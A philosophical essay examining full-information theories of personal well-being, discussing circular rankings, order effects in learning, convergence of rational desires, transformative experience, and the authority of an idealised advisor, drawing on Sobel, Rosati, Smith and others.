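The evaluators can't produce a circle if all three use the actual woman's current standards and those standards put the lives on a single scale. But then living the lives could correct only her beliefs about them, and Sobel wanted information to be able to change her ends as well. Adding an evaluator who knows all three lives would also prevent a circle, though she would have to keep more in mind than the others do. If the woman has a thousand possible lives, a circle could run through any number of them, so the theorist would be moving back toward one evaluator who knows everything. Letting the three evaluators vote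 would not help, because each life has one verdict for it and one against it.

Perhaps the theorist should accept that some lives have no ranking. A commenter on gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that surveys replies to Sobel, suggests this for cases where some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another. The commenter thinks an account of well-being may leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of "bald" leaves some heads unclassified. This is reasonable for lives that are close in value, but less satisfying for the nun and the surgeon, since people most want advice on this kind of choice. The circle also differs from a borderline case of baldness because all its verdicts are clear.

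Sobel's thought that some comparisons could be left out raises a further difficulty. With a thousand lives, Campbell's procedure takes 499,500 comparisons. An evaluator who could count on her preferences being consistent could sort the lives with fewer than nine thousand. But if she leaves comparisons out, she may never discover that her preferences are circular. Suppose she would prefer surgery to the hills, the hills to the convent, and the convent to surgery. If she makes only the first two comparisons, she will put surgery first. If she instead compares only the convent with surgery and surgery with the hills, she will put the convent first.

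Comparing lives in pairs also doesn't help much with the cases that trouble Rosati. She opens *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) with choices such as a secular life or a religious one, and asks how we could compare the loves and hates we would have "as the different persons we would become". These choices already involve only two lives. An evaluator who has to remember just two lives is less likely to be overwhelmed or go mad, but if she can't fairly assess both a nun's life and a surgeon's, having fewer lives to compare won't help her.

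### Rating each life on its own

An isolatable theory avoids circular rankings because it scores each life separately. If the surgeon's life scores 74 percent, the shepherd's 70 and the nun's 65, they rank in that order. Each score comes from the preferences of the person living that life, so no evaluator has to know more than one life.

The theorist still has to decide which preferences to count. Suppose a woman wanted as a child to drive a fire truck but gave up the idea long ago. It would be strange if her life as a contented accountant were worse because she never drove one. Sobel discusses this example elsewhere in the book, when asking what gives a person reasons to act. He suggests counting only "now-for-now" desires, those a person has at a given time about that same time. The same restriction would exclude her childhood desire here.

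Scoring by percentage also favors people who want little. A woman who satisfies three of her four equally strong desires scores 75 percent, while a woman who satisfies 74 of a hundred such desires scores 74 percent. Someone who wants only food and sleep might score very well. The theorist could instead add up satisfied desires, giving more weight to stronger ones, but he would then again need a common scale to compare the strength of a nun's desires with that of a surgeon's.

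Bramble objects by asking how his preferences about his own life could have authority if he knows little about the other lives he might have led. A woman may want her marriage to continue exactly as it is because she has never known a kind husband. Her preference is satisfied, but that tells us little about whether the marriage is good for her. The objection is weaker when she wants a headache to stop, since she can have an informed preference about that without knowing about other lives. An isolatable theory therefore works best for simple likes and dislikes and worst for cases like the marriage, where correcting a person's desires with information seemed most useful.

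### Facts without the experience

Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis that gwern summarises, rejects the demand for experience. He thinks an evaluator could assess a life well using only propositional knowledge (knowledge of facts that someone could state), without adopting the point of view of the person who lives it. Tupa finds it hard to see how "knowledge of what something is like is evaluative in any important sense". He also argues that Sobel holds the evaluator's judgment to a higher standard than even our most reliable everyday judgments can meet.

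If Tupa is right, the problem of taking in every life largely disappears, because learning one fact about a life doesn't generally prevent a person from learning another. Anyone can know, for example, both that a first kiss was thrilling and that a later marriage lasted forty years.

Tupa is right that knowing what something is like doesn't settle its value. Two people can know exactly how coffee tastes, and one can love it while the other hates it. Sobel's example is a man who has never wanted pineapple but would love it if he tried it. That fact is what matters to him, and we can tell him it in a sentence. But the sentence is informative only because it describes how he would react to the taste, so he is relying on the verdict of a version of himself who has tried it.

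This does no harm with pineapple, because every version of him who tries it will presumably agree. With the convent, the evaluator might read in the woman's file that as a nun she would think her life the best she could have had, but that as a surgeon she would think life as a nun wasted. Even though both could be true, the evaluator still has to decide how much each reaction should count, and adding more reactions to the file won't settle that.

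Tupa could reply that she reads the file and then simply prefers one life. That is a possible theory of well-being, but it gives up Sobel's reason for informing her so thoroughly, which was to make sure she wanted the life as it really is and not just as she pictured it. How much is lost depends on whether someone can read an accurate description of a nun's life and still picture it wrongly. I think people often do this with much simpler things, such as having a baby or moving to the country.

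If facts about a life are enough, the evaluator may become unnecessary. The commenter who would leave some lives unranked also suggests finding out what causes people's desires to change as they become better informed. The likely candidates are fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. Once we had a good theory of this, we could look directly at how much of each a life contains, and "kick away the ladder" of informed advisers. This would be a sensible way to estimate what most people would want. But a particular woman may care very little for intimacy even when she knows all about it. A theorist who then chooses the general theory over what she would want has given up the view that her own informed desires determine what is good for her.

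### Asking for less

Tupa reduces the experience that the evaluator needs but not the number of facts. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, remarks that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. He doesn't pursue the idea because he defends a theory with no information condition, on which a person's actual desires count. Such a theory needs no idealised evaluator, so the arguments above don't apply to it. But it can't use better information to change what a person wants for its own sake.

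In gwern's view, Sobel's argument depends on requiring that the evaluator never make a mistake. If she is allowed mistakes, she can also be incompletely informed. Gwern adds that no ethical system could meet a requirement to never make mistakes. For example, a bomb might be set to destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so any agent could face a case it couldn't judge.

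This defends a method for giving advice much better than it defends a definition. If something is good for a person because an evaluator wants it for them, leaving out a fact may change what is good for that person, rather than causing the evaluator to misjudge it. Anyone who defines well-being with less than full information therefore has to explain why the missing information doesn't matter.

Some comparisons plainly don't require the evaluator to experience both lives. Another commenter on gwern's post imagines that Alice and Bob each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which is better. But as someone pointed out in reply, we can also see at a glance that some computer programs will stop, and this doesn't give us a method for determining whether the rest will.

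Elson, in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, discusses views he calls "sub-ideal", which correct a person's false beliefs without giving her every true one. He is writing about reasons for action, but the idea applies easily to what is good for a person. It works for someone who wrongly believes her glass contains gin, and for the woman about to drink bleach. It works less well for the man who has never tasted pineapple, because he may have no false beliefs about it to correct. In that case, the theorist can no longer explain why trying it would be good for him.

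A theorist might instead give the evaluator whatever information is available. Norlin notes that Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. Loeb objects to limiting the evaluator to the science of the person's own day, because what is good for her would then depend too much on when she lived. A patient in 1800 whose doctors all believed in bleeding might well have wanted it, given the best information he could get, but it would be odd to conclude that it was good for him.

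Norlin suggests redefining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept such an account. It gives a better result for the patient, who could presumably have understood that bleeding was harmful if somebody had told him. Norlin also warns against assuming that less information makes a person's good more relative to her. A theorist can expect people to want different lives, or to agree, however much information the theory requires, though people tend to associate full information with a viewpoint from which everyone would see the same thing.

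Norlin's condition may not pick out a single body of knowledge, even though it asks only for what the person can know. A woman may be able to know what it is like to be a nun who has never doubted, or what it is like to have been an unbeliever all her life, but not both, because learning either would prevent her from learning the other. The version of her who entered the convent young and the version who never went near it could both have learned as much as was possible for them and still give her opposite advice.

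## Does the order in which a person learns things change what she ends up wanting?

The woman who entered the convent young and the woman who never went near it gave opposite advice partly because each knew things that the other could not. Suppose instead that two fully informed versions of a person know the same things but learned them in a different order. If they still give her opposite advice, her good can't be defined as what she would want if she were fully informed, because there is no single thing she would want.

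### Experiences that commute

A simple model treats the evaluator's standards and memories at a given moment as her state, and each experience as a function that takes one state and returns another. Two functions commute if applying them in either order gives the same result, as adding 3 and adding 5 do. Adding 3 and doubling do not commute, because starting from 10, adding first gives 26 and doubling first gives 23. If every pair of experiences commutes, the evaluator can have the same experiences in any order and end up in the same state.

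Suppose a woman is choosing between an adventurous life and a quiet one. Let w be the weight she gives to adventure, from 0 to 1. She prefers the adventurous life if w is above 0.5 and the quiet one if it is below 0.5, and she starts at 0.5. Experience A, a month of climbing, moves w halfway to 1, so w becomes (w + 1)/2. Experience B, a month in a cottage by a lake, moves w halfway to 0, so w becomes w/2.

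The same two months leave her with different preferences depending on their order. If she climbs first, w rises to 0.75, and the cottage then halves it to 0.375, so she prefers the quiet life. If she goes to the cottage first, w falls to 0.25, and climbing then raises it to 0.625, so she prefers adventure.

Her starting point makes little difference. She ends at (w + 1)/4 if she climbs first and at w/4 + 1/2, which is 0.25 higher, if she visits the cottage first. For any starting weight strictly between 0 and 1, the first result is below 0.5 and the second is above it. Even a woman who starts at 0.95, with a strong preference for the mountains, will choose the quiet life if she visits the cottage last.

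Repeating the two months doesn't settle the matter. If she keeps climbing and then going to the cottage, her weight after each visit to the cottage is 0.375, then about 0.344, then about 0.336, with its distance from 1/3 shrinking to a quarter each time. Eventually her weight is practically 1/3 whenever she leaves the cottage and 2/3 whenever she comes down from the mountains. It keeps alternating, so her advice depends on the month in which someone asks her. Campbell lets his evaluator go back into a life whenever she is unsure about it. That is sensible if she is measuring how satisfying the life was, but this woman could go back as often as she liked without becoming sure.

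The size of the effect depends on how much each experience changes her. If climbing moves her a fraction *a* of the way toward 1, and the cottage moves her a fraction *b* of the way toward 0, the two orders leave her *a* × *b* apart. If both fractions are 0.5, the gap is 0.25, and if both are 0.1, it is 0.01. So the order of two mild experiences hardly matters, but a life contains many such experiences, and their combined order can matter a lot. If each month moves her a tenth of the way, fifty months of climbing followed by fifty at the cottage leave her at about 0.005, while the reverse order leaves her at about 0.995.

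### Two ways of settling down

This woman stays equally impressionable for ever, and most people don't. Suppose instead that she keeps a running average, in which her original 0.5 is the first entry, a month of climbing adds an entry of 1 and a month at the cottage adds an entry of 0. Climbing first takes her to 0.75, as before, but the cottage is then only one entry out of three, so it takes her to 0.5. The other order also takes her to 0.5, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its entries.

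To get this result, she has to let her second experience move her a third of the way, her third a quarter of the way, and so on. An evaluator with a perfect memory could perhaps do this by rating each experience as she has it and averaging the ratings at the end. But this works only if her reaction to the cottage is the same whether or not she has already been climbing. If a month at the cottage is peaceful for someone who has never climbed and dull for someone who has, her rating will depend on whether she climbed first, and averaging won't remove the difference.

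A Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, settles in another way. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls jumps around at first, but each new ball makes less difference than the last, and the share eventually settles. The final share differs from run to run, and before the first draw every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

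Suppose the share of red balls represents the weight the woman gives to adventure. Her present tastes and some luck determine what she does next, and whatever she does strengthens her taste for it. If she happens to go climbing first, the chance that she eventually settles on adventure rises from one half to three quarters. Once she has settled, nothing will look wrong to her, and another year of reflection will hardly change her mind. She therefore meets the condition of stability, although another version of her has settled just as firmly on the quiet life.

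Two red balls and a blue one leave the urn in the same state whichever comes first, so the urn isn't sensitive to order in the way that climbing and the cottage were. But early draws influence which balls come later, so the two versions of the woman end up with different collections of experiences. A defender of full information can fairly object that a fully informed evaluator has every experience, so her tastes can't restrict what she learns. The urn is therefore a worse model of Railton's fully informed A+ than of extrapolation, where a person looks into whatever interests her and runs out of time. But even A+ may resemble the urn a little, since he can know everything and still spend most of his time thinking about the part he likes.

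### Do people's judgments depend on order?

Standard theories of choice assume that the order of learning makes no difference. In *Order matters*, a thesis on economic decisions, Hu, Pessiglione and colleagues (2019) point out that in these theories a person reads the values of her options from a stable utility function, so how she acquires information should not affect what she chooses.

Order might matter because of what psychologists call information distortion. Someone comparing two apartments reads that one has a lovely kitchen and begins to favour it. She then reads the next fact about that apartment more kindly than she would have without a favourite. This helps whichever option leads early, whereas the woman in the climbing example favoured whatever she had done last. So even a theorist who knows that order matters may not know whether it gives the advantage to what comes early or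 what comes late.

*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports experiments on distortion in risky choices. Distortion weakened over four similar problems but was still significant in the fourth. In an experiment with 214 people, it grew stronger when the information they had already seen stayed in view, apparently because going over it again strengthened the preference they were forming. A better memory might therefore not protect the evaluator from order effects, since having everything in front of her may give her more chances to reread it in favour of the option she already likes. In a test with 223 people, the questions asked along the way had no significant effect on the final choices.

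In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read moral scenarios affected the judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some of the scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be worse to harm someone as a means than as a foreseen side effect. For example, pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people harms him as a means, while diverting the trolley toward one person harms that person as a side effect. Other scenarios concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether luck affects how much blame a person deserves.

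Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among philosophers again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). This time they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but the delay did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it. This makes it less likely that the philosophers in the earlier study were just answering too fast, though the later study is not an independent replication because the same two researchers ran both.

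Answering a questionnaire is still very different from ideal reflection. The participants spent a few minutes on cases about strangers, and some of them may have had no firm view to begin with. A fully informed philosopher would also know about order effects, including that she had considered the push before the diversion and what she would have said if she had considered them in the opposite order. That knowledge might make her less confident, but it would not settle which of the two answers she should keep.

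The result about principles is more worrying than the result about cases. A judgment about a trolley case may fade by the next morning, but a philosopher who comes away with a principle may use it to judge many later cases, and those judgments may then seem to support the principle. In this way, a small accident early on could have a large effect later, though the experiments are too short to show this happening.

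### The same fact, presented differently

A list of facts doesn't specify the order in which a person learns them or how they are presented to her. Loeb argues that desires also depend on how a person receives information. He attributes the failure of full-information theories partly to their causal approach, on which a person's good depends on what the information would cause her to desire. But a fact causes a desire only when someone learns it, and she has to learn it in some particular way. The woman who is thinking of becoming a climber can read that 98 out of 100 people on a certain route come home, or that two die. She can also watch a film of one of them falling. She may want different things in each case, even though she knows the same death rate.

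Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a version of this. They used a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which people choose between two programmes for fighting a disease. Researchers can describe the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. The description affected the philosophers' choices at least as much as those of other academics.

Velleman points out that there are many ways to change a person so that she can know everything, which raises a similar problem. One version of the woman might have a vast memory for figures and take in the climbing deaths as a table, while another might have a vast visual imagination and picture every fall. Both know everything about the route, but the one who has pictured the falls may never go near it. In the model, "learning the death rate" is therefore a family of functions rather than a single one, so two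 evaluators could disagree even if they learned every fact in the same order.

Brandt requires a person to take in the information repeatedly and vividly, so glancing at a table isn't enough. But he doesn't specify whether she should vividly picture the fall or the view from the top, and repetition can make an order effect worse. Suppose the woman spends ten evenings vividly imagining the mountains and then ten imagining the lake, and each evening moves her halfway, as each month did. She ends with a weight below 0.001, or above 0.999 if she starts with the lake.

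Even if a theorist asked for every possible presentation of every fact, the presentations would still have to come in some order, and the collection might be unbalanced. For example, there are many ways to picture a fatal fall, and perhaps fewer ways to picture an uneventful walk back to the car.

### Would fully rational people agree?

If Michael Smith was right in *The Moral Problem* (1994), the order of learning would not matter in the end, because all fully rational people would want the same things. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the book as an attempt to reconcile the beliefs that morality is objective and that it motivates people. Smith's solution was to base a person's reasons on what she would want if she were fully rational, and to argue that everyone's wants would then converge.

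Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, distinguishes two of Smith's claims. The first is that nobody has any reasons of this kind unless fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and the second is that we can be fairly confident they would. By a fully rational agent, Smith means someone who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, exercises her imagination properly, is not depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together. This definition doesn't require her to want anything in particular, so her agreement with other fully rational agents would be a discovery, not part of the definition.

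Smith treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, which is his answer to the objection that it is hard to believe every rational person prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. He prefers beer and somebody else prefers wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar that sells good wine. The two drinkers therefore agree about what to do in each other's circumstances.

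Sobel accepts that this works for tastes but thinks it doesn't work for ideals. He takes the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. But Gibbard wants to avoid being cruel even if he comes to want to be. Some ideals are personal. A man may want to dress well even in a future where he no longer cares about clothes, without thinking that other people are irrational if they dress badly. Rational agents would therefore fully converge only if they agreed about which of their preferences are mere tastes and shared all their ideals.

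The same distinction applies to the version of the woman who went climbing and the version who stayed at the cottage. If they treat their preferences as tastes, both can agree that someone who loves quiet should have a quiet life and someone who loves adventure should have an adventurous one. That doesn't help the actual woman, who is at 0.5 and wants to know which of the two to become. And if the climber now thinks a quiet life is cowardly, the two won't even agree that someone who loves quiet should have one.

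Smith also argues from history that we should expect convergence, because moral argument tends to bring people into agreement and has ended disputes that once looked permanent. The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends *The Moral Problem* more abstractly, by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which people can justify without relying on experience. It claims that we have as much reason to expect fully coherent sets of desires to converge as to expect fully coherent sets of a priori beliefs to do so. The comparison is less reassuring than it could be, because it is unclear what a mistaken desire looks like. The woman who preferred the cottage can go back over both months without finding a mistake, whereas a mathematician who went wrong early in a proof can often find the bad step.

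Sobel replies to the historical argument by saying that people have often reached moral agreement for reasons that have little to do with rationality. The arguments were often illogical or factually wrong, or their audience was in no position to object. Sometimes the speaker was simply persuasive, and often everyone already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases where good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel notes that Smith sympathises with Derek Parfit's view that non-religious ethics is still very young. If that view is right, centuries of agreement that rested on religion are poor evidence of what well-informed people would agree about without it.

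Every run of the Pólya urn settles on some share, so a person who watched only one run might conclude that it had been heading for that share all along. We have also seen only one run of human history. Even if people's moral views are settling, and for good reasons, this doesn't show that they would have settled in the same place if the arguments had come up in a different order.

Sobel also rejects the claim that reasons depend on convergence. On Smith's view, a person would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her, if some other fully rational agents had different desires. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He would also disagree with the weaker view that a person has a reason only for what all rational agents would want in her circumstances, but he thinks it would at least avoid that consequence.

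Thirty years after his book, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls his argument for convergence a failure. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each adjusts his principles and his judgments about cases until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium, while carefully considering the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. Smith would like to say that at least one of them started from bad premises, but he could identify the bad premises only if he already knew what is desirable, and he had hoped to use convergence to establish that anything is desirable.

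Smith now defends a narrower kind of convergence. He argues that an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, and that other agents, or her own later self, can prevent her from doing so. He concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't settle most of how a person wants to live. The climber and the woman at the cottage can both want to help others and not interfere with them, and still want different lives for themselves. On nonmoral matters, Smith still thinks that a person's reasons depend on what she happens to desire.

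Sobel seems to have much the better of this dispute, but his own view still faces a problem. He thinks different people can rationally end up with different desires because they start with different desires. In discussing Smith, he assumes that a person's actual desires determine what she would want after deliberating properly. Smith describes the same kind of view in 2024 by saying that the ideal agent's desires are a function of the actual agent's. Both descriptions assume that each starting point leads to just one result, which is false if the woman at 0.5 can reach either 0.375 or 0.625. So a theorist who gives up convergence between people still needs convergence among the fully informed versions of one person, and Sobel's arguments against Smith do not establish it.

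### Can one order be the right one?

The theorist could avoid the problem by choosing an order, and sometimes there are good reasons to choose a particular one. Teachers put arithmetic before algebra because students can't understand algebra without it, and the evaluator has to have her first kiss before the others. But such constraints leave many orders open, and no order can satisfy them if each of two experiences has to come before the other to be understood.

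If the right order is the one in which the woman would naturally have come across things, then what is good for her depends on accidents, such as whether her aunt owned a cottage. Full information was supposed to remove that dependence. She could choose the order herself, but she would be choosing before she knew anything about the effects of each order. If somebody explained those effects to her, she would be choosing which person to become, and her choice might depend on which effect she heard about first.

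Choosing an order by its results is probably illegitimate, though tempting. If a father insists that his daughter read the accident reports before she sees any photographs of the mountains, he presumably chose that order because he already has a view about whether she should climb. Sobel quotes a general version of this objection from Arthur Ripstein, who argues that a theorist can choose between possible idealisations only by looking at their results, and needs some independent standard to judge those results. Sobel disagrees, because he thinks a theorist can prefer one idealisation to another without looking at what the evaluator ends up wanting. This disagreement is part of his larger dispute with Enoch.

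### Accurate forecasts and a changed taster

Enoch compares the evaluator with a watch as part of a dilemma for subjectivists. As Sobel sets it out, the dilemma leaves them with no reason to idealise a person's desires. They have a natural reason to give authority to her actual desires, but then their theory gives hopeless answers. Idealised desires give better answers, but the obvious reason for using them assumes that there is an independent good for them to match.

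Enoch considers several replies to his argument. A subjectivist might say that getting better answers is reason enough to idealise, but Enoch responds that a theorist could invent any number of theories with the right answers, so a good theory needs more than that. David Lewis suggested that idealising follows ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether they want something often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that values exist independently of them and that imagination helps them find those values. He allows that his argument is no problem for subjectivists who say openly that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because many leading subjectivists say exactly that.

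Sobel adds that it would be odd to idealise just to get the answers one wanted, because people often complain that nobody could find out what a fully informed person would want. He also denies that actual desires have special authority. Enoch thinks they do because a person's good must not be alien to her, but she may find some of her actual desires alien. A man who hates his craving for cigarettes would not find his good less alien if the craving counted toward it.

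This is a convincing answer to why anyone would idealise, but path dependence complicates the comparison with a watch. If two watches show different times, at most one is right, and their owner can look for the fault. Somebody who uses informed desires only to estimate an independent good can treat two disagreeing evaluators the same way. But according to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, typical idealisers take the informed response to constitute the fact about what is good or what there is reason to do. They therefore have no further fact they could use to tell which evaluator has gone wrong.

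Sobel idealises because the evaluator needs an accurate forecast of each option, and he thinks this reason can also guide a choice between idealisations. In his example, ice-cream testers vary the order of tasting and discount a result that toothpaste has spoiled, without knowing or caring which flavour will win.

The method depends on the taster recovering between sessions, so that the same person, with the same tastes, tries each order. If the testers tried it with the woman who starts at 0.5, they would get 0.375 from one order and 0.625 from the other, which average to 0.5, her starting point. If she had started at 0.6, they would get 0.4 and 0.65, which average to 0.525. In this example, whichever side of 0.5 she starts on, the average falls on the same side.

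Sobel can reply that the forecasts do not depend on order. There is a fact about what a month of climbing would be like for this woman if she went now, and another about what a month at the lake would be like if she went there instead. In the amnesia model, the evaluator would learn both facts. This reply seems right, and it resolves every case in which an earlier experience only prevents the evaluator from learning what a later one is like.

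But the evaluator also has to prefer one of the months, and she can't do that until she remembers both. Suppose she thinks about the mountains first, then judges the lake as a climber would. Another version of her thinks about the lake first and finds the month in the mountains noisy and vain. Both have the same two accurate forecasts. Sobel's complaint about uninformed desires was that a person may want something only because she imagines it falsely. Neither evaluator makes that mistake, so requiring accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

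Sobel mentions another possible rationale for idealising, but sets it aside because he doubts that subjectivists have usually had it in mind. On this view, the function of reason is to discover what is true, so a person's desires are less arbitrary the more truths shape them. This doesn't help either, since both evaluators know all the truths.

He could instead have the forecasts judged by the woman's current standards. The order in which she thinks about them would then make no difference, because her standards would stay fixed. But Sobel wanted to let information change what a person wants for its own sake. This approach would also give no advice to a woman who is exactly undecided between adventure and quiet.

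How serious this problem is depends on how often experience changes a person without teaching her anything. Perhaps the climber finds the lake dull because she now notices something she had missed, such as how little she talked to anyone there. In that case, the version of her who loves the lake has left something out of her forecast, and Sobel can tell her to go back and look. The two versions might agree once each had noticed everything the other had. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were not obviously missing any facts, since they read the same few sentences in different orders, but they were not choosing how to live.

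## Whose verdict counts when reflection changes the person?

Suppose a woman strongly prefers adventure to quiet at twenty, but has the opposite preference at sixty. A theorist could fully inform her at either age, producing two idealised versions of her who may give her opposite advice. This is the "too many voices" objection, one of four that Sobel raised in 1994. The two advisors could disagree even if they learned the same things in the same order, because they started out wanting different things.

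The theorist could pick one age, but it is hard to see why the advisor idealised at forty-three, for example, would be the right one. He could combine the verdicts, but he would need a rule for doing so. Or he could deny that the advisors disagree. *Against utilitarianism* lists among the possible rebuttals the claim that a fully informed agent at any one time will agree with herself at all other times. This is a large claim about human psychology, and it needs evidence.

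The months of climbing and of living by the lake could bring the woman's advisors to agree. Suppose the weight she gives to adventure is 0.9 when she is twenty and 0.1 when she is sixty. Climbing first and then staying at the cottage moves the younger woman to 0.475 and the older to 0.275. Both weights are below 0.5, so both women now recommend the quiet life, and a second round moves them to about 0.37 and 0.32. But they agree only because the experiences have nearly erased what each of them started with. If a process is strong enough to make all her advisors agree, their advice may depend very little on what she originally valued.

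Even choosing an age may not produce one lasting verdict. Shemmer points out that a person learns something by living through each new moment, so nobody can ever finish acquiring this kind of information. The informed self may therefore want something tomorrow that he doesn't want today. If his wishes for his actual self change too, the theory gives no settled answer.

### Experiences that change what a person cares about

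Much of the change between the ages of twenty and sixty is gradual, but some experiences change a person's outlook quickly. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit that people either love or despise and whose taste no one can learn from a description.

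An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they fundamentally care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the plain term "transformative" for experiences that do both, such as falling in love for the first time.

Having a child is a harder case for a full-information account than tasting durian, which is no harder than Sobel's pineapple. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had that very child, and that even a person's higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, may differ before and after the decision. A woman who doesn't want children may also dread becoming someone who wants them, yet she may be very glad of that change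 once she has a daughter.

Loeb opens his paper with changes of desire that look like obvious progress. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. The new information shows what was wrong with the old desire. The mother's love for her daughter doesn't correct her earlier preference in this way. Before the birth there was no particular child for her to be wrong about, and if she had conceived a month later she would presumably love a different child just as much.

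If the mother would also have grown attached to a life without children, she will approve of her choice whichever way she goes. Rosati similarly observes that whichever path we take in a large choice, we will come to value some of what we find there. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the opposite pattern, in which a person knows that he will prefer to be unmarried if he marries and married if he doesn't. Asking the later self doesn't help either person choose, because its verdict would be the same whichever option they took.

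### The final self

Full-information accounts usually count the verdict of the self at the end of the process, because she knows the most. Rosati asks why the actual person should care what this altered self wants. As Shemmer reports her argument, Rosati assumes that if something is good for a person, learning that she would want it under the right conditions must have some pull on her, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to her. But the person may reply that the fully informed self is not really her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order black bottom pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

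Whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is only partly an empirical question, although Norlin thinks it is empirical and does not pursue it further. A survey would not show whether the advisor's wishes deserve any weight, because people follow bad advice from those they admire and ignore good advice when they are angry.

Rosati allows that an informed advisor can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor addresses the concerns that made someone seek advice. If a woman holding a glass of bleach wants to know whether it is safe to drink, her advisor can tell her. But a woman who fears that having a child would mean losing her friends and her work gets much less help from an advisor who no longer minds losing them. Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed would change a person's character so much that nobody could be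 sure it hadn't introduced repugnant traits.

A further objection to full-information accounts is that they identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that these ideals are among her motives, so the account can include them. He also claims that full information changes her motives for the better, but that has to mean better by somebody's standards. If the changed self is the judge, it could approve almost any change, but if the unchanged self is the judge, the final self isn't really deciding.

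The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why a person's later approval of a change in their values is weak evidence that the change was good. Someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make the victim describe the experience as seeing the light.

Carlsmith also doubts that people would recognise their fully informed selves. His own might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold all the information. In his example, this being recommends a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human concept fits. The machines are probably not conscious, and the closest comparisons the being can offer are happiness and abstract jazz. It warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but this doesn't tell him whether the process would improve his judgment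 or ruin it.

Sarch (2010) offers a defender of the final self another reply, which is to reject internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that nothing can make a person's life better in itself unless she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for some form of the view and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the actual person might not need to be moved at all by the advisor's wishes. But this reply is awkward for a full-information theorist, since one of the main reasons for basing a person's good on her desires was to keep it connected with what moves her.

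### Better off dead

Sobel fears that the advisor may decide her actual self is so limited that she would be better off dead. Having known a far better condition, the advisor may see her actual self as people see themselves after an accident causes them severe mental damage. Death may sometimes be better for a person, but this advisor might recommend it only because her actual self's life falls so far short of her own. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses the worry as an obvious anthropomorphism. That seems too quick when the advisor is an idealised human being, who could well keep some human reactions.

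Yudkowsky replies that the worry may come from judging outcomes as gains and losses from one's own position. People typically mind a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as much as they enjoy an equal gain, and experimenters can exploit this asymmetry to produce circular preferences. He thinks anyone extrapolating a consistent set of wishes has to remove the inconsistency anyway. The advisor would then judge outcomes directly rather than as changes from her own position. She would also keep an accurate model of the actual woman, so she would know that an improvement that looked small to the advisor could be a large and joyful gain for the woman.

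To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, let the advisor's life be worth 100, the actual woman's 20 and death 0. An advisor who treats the woman's life as a loss relative to her own, and doubles losses, scores that life at −160. If she leaves death at 0, because a dead woman has no disappointing life to compare with anyone's, death ranks higher. If she also counts death as a loss from 100, it scores −200 and the woman's life ranks higher. Ranking death above the woman's life therefore comes from measuring life from 100 and death from 0, not from doubling losses. Yudkowsky's advisor compares 20 with 0 and wants the woman to live.

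His reply works if the advisor still agrees that the woman's life is worth 20. But suppose becoming informed has convinced the advisor that a life without difficult mathematics is worse than nothing. She might rate the woman's life at −5 without comparing it with her own, and she would still rate it at −5 after she stopped thinking in gains and losses. To avoid this, the theorist has to limit how far the advisor's standards can move from the woman's.

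### The starting self

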